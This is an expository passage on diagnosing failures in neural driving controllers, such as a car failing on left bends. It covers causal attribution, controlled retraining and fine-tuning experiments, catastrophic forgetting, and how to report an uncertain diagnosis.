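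When the suspected causes influence each other, each one's share of the drop in performance also depends on assumptions. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model's performance drops by the same amount under two causal stories, but the right explanation differs. Data alone generally can't determine which story is true. For instance, if a car does worse in a region with sharper bends and slower traffic, the slower traffic may deserve its own share, or it may just be an effect of the bends.

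There is still good reason to start with single changes. In *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models*, Savoie and Frey (2012) asked engineers to improve a design using a model that contained a deliberate mistake. Of the 27 who changed one factor at a time, 14 noticed the mistake, compared with 1 of the 27 who used an efficient plan that changed several factors between runs. A result that looks wrong is much easier to recognise when only one thing has changed. With two suspected causes, the four versions in the table include both single changes, so the engineer can spot wrong results more easily and still detect an interaction.

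### Does a successful repair reveal the cause?

The main objection to this approach is that a repair can work without revealing the original cause, because a faulty network can often be repaired in many ways. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a random search through possible settings often did better than AutoTrainer, which looks for specific training problems and applies a matching repair. Ordinary robot software has a similar problem. Seegers and colleagues cite a study of 221 bugs in which failures often involved several components, even when the repair changed only one file.

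*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) explains why preventing a failure and reproducing it are different problems. In one example, a simulated car with a neural controller crashes on a track with several obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash without the others. But removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent it, although those two can't reproduce the crash by themselves. An investigator therefore can't substitute one kind of result for the other.

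The objection is right about a repair without any controls. If the engineer in the left-bend case had only added left bends and seen the failures drop, several explanations would remain:

- Any extra data or training would have helped. The version with more straight road makes this very unlikely.
- The network needed practice with bends in general. Adding two hours of right bends instead would then help almost as much.
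- The car's steering is offset to the right, and recordings from the same car taught the network to compensate. The car should then also drive too far to the right on straight roads.
- The existing left bends had too little weight in training, which a version that repeats them would reveal.

An even better test is to try to produce the failure deliberately, by removing right bends from the original data until they are as rare as left bends and then training new networks on it. If a shortage of left bends causes the failures on left bends, these networks should fail on right bends at a rate of roughly 60%. Few other causes would produce this result.

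The engineer should write down such predictions before training the networks, including the results that would count against the favoured explanation. Otherwise it's too easy to explain afterwards why any result fits. A prediction of "at least 30 points from left bends and less than 10 from straight road" could easily have failed, so its success is evidence for the explanation.

These tests can't show how the shortage arose. Perhaps the data collectors always drove clockwise around the same track and so met mostly right bends. If so, the next dataset will have the same gap unless someone changes the route, but only the collection records could confirm this. The counterfactual definition of a cause is still enough for deciding how to repair this network.

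### The cost of retraining

If each network takes about two weeks to train, as PilotNet did in 2020, the 25 networks in the left-bend case would take 50 weeks to train one after another, or two weeks with 25 times as much hardware. Testing every combination of four changes would require 16 versions with five networks each. Training those 80 networks one after another would take about three years.

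Bojarski and colleagues saved some work by processing the training images once and storing them for later experiments, including repeats with different seeds. They also worked hard to make training reproducible, so that the same settings give the same network. Comparing versions on a small part of the data first, as the group did to choose its image resolution, also saves work, but a network's best design can depend on how much data it has.

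Fine-tuning, which trains a finished network for a short time longer, takes much less computing time still. In the left-bend case, the engineer could make two copies of each of the five original networks and fine-tune one on left bends and the other on an equal amount of straight road. Both copies start from the same weights, so comparing them cancels out most of the differences between seeds. If each run takes a day, the whole comparison takes ten days.

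Fine-tuning can make a network forget earlier skills. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two driving planners on seven groups of scenarios in turn. The planners receive the positions of other road users, so image processing played no part. In 24 series of updates, none of the final planners was measurably better than the original in closed-loop driving. One planner, PlanTF, had a smaller open-loop error than the original in 6 of 12 series, but drove worse in all 12.

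In one series of updates to all its weights, PlanTF failed 19 of the 32 scenarios it had previously passed and passed only 4 new ones. The order of the groups could matter more than the seed. With one method, the closed-loop score of the other planner, Diffusion Planner, fell from 0.82 to 0.32 with one seed and 0.36 with another, but only to 0.78 when the groups came in reverse order. Seven successive updates are a harsher test than one short diagnostic run, but a single run carries the same kind of risk.

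Adjusting fewer weights partly prevents forgetting. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that full fine-tuning caused severe forgetting in driving models that process images and language. One fine-tuned model missed kerbs and rocks that its predecessor had detected. Freezing some layers or training only small added components reduced the forgetting, but the models also learned the new task less well. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) also reports severe forgetting from full fine-tuning, with only marginal gains in the overall score.

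Mixing old examples with the new ones also helps. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) combines about 51,000 new samples with original training data in a ratio of 7 to 3. In the ContinualDrive tests, replaying a few stored examples from earlier groups almost eliminated Diffusion Planner's losses. In one series, it lost 28 scenarios and gained 2 without replay, but lost 1 and gained 2 with it.

Forgetting can hide the effect of the new data. When Fremont and colleagues fine-tuned TaxiNet with extra images of the runway crossing, its overall success fell, but that doesn't show that the original training data covered the crossing well. A failed fine-tuning run may also mean that the training was too short to change what the network had already learned. Fine-tuning is also a poor way to test a wider network or a sharper image, because the new parts start untrained. An engineer should therefore use fine-tuning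 to choose the most promising explanation, then confirm it with full training.

### Reporting an uncertain diagnosis

A good report gives the size of each effect, its uncertainty and the explanations that haven't been ruled out. For the left-bend case, it might state that two more hours of left bends reduced failures by 52 points (45 to 59), while two more hours of straight road reduced them by 1 point (−6 to 8). It would also note that the tests don't exclude smaller contributions from the network's width or the labels, and that the remaining 8% of failures are still unexplained. Colleagues need these details to question the conclusion that the network lacked left bends.

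The report should also state how many drives and seeds each figure comes from, and whether the engineer made the predictions before or after seeing the results. If the networks were fine-tuned, it should state how many scenarios they began to pass and how many they began to fail, as Li and colleagues do, because an average can hide new failures.

In the case with two joint causes, neither change alone is enough, but both together prevent most failures. If someone insists on percentages of blame, the report should name the method that produced them and include all four failure rates.

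Sometimes investigators have only a recording and cannot repeat the drive or retrain the network. The best they can produce is a ranked list of possible causes, each with the evidence for and against it and the easiest test that could rule it out. The list should separate causes that a test has ruled out from those nobody has tested, since readers easily confuse the two.
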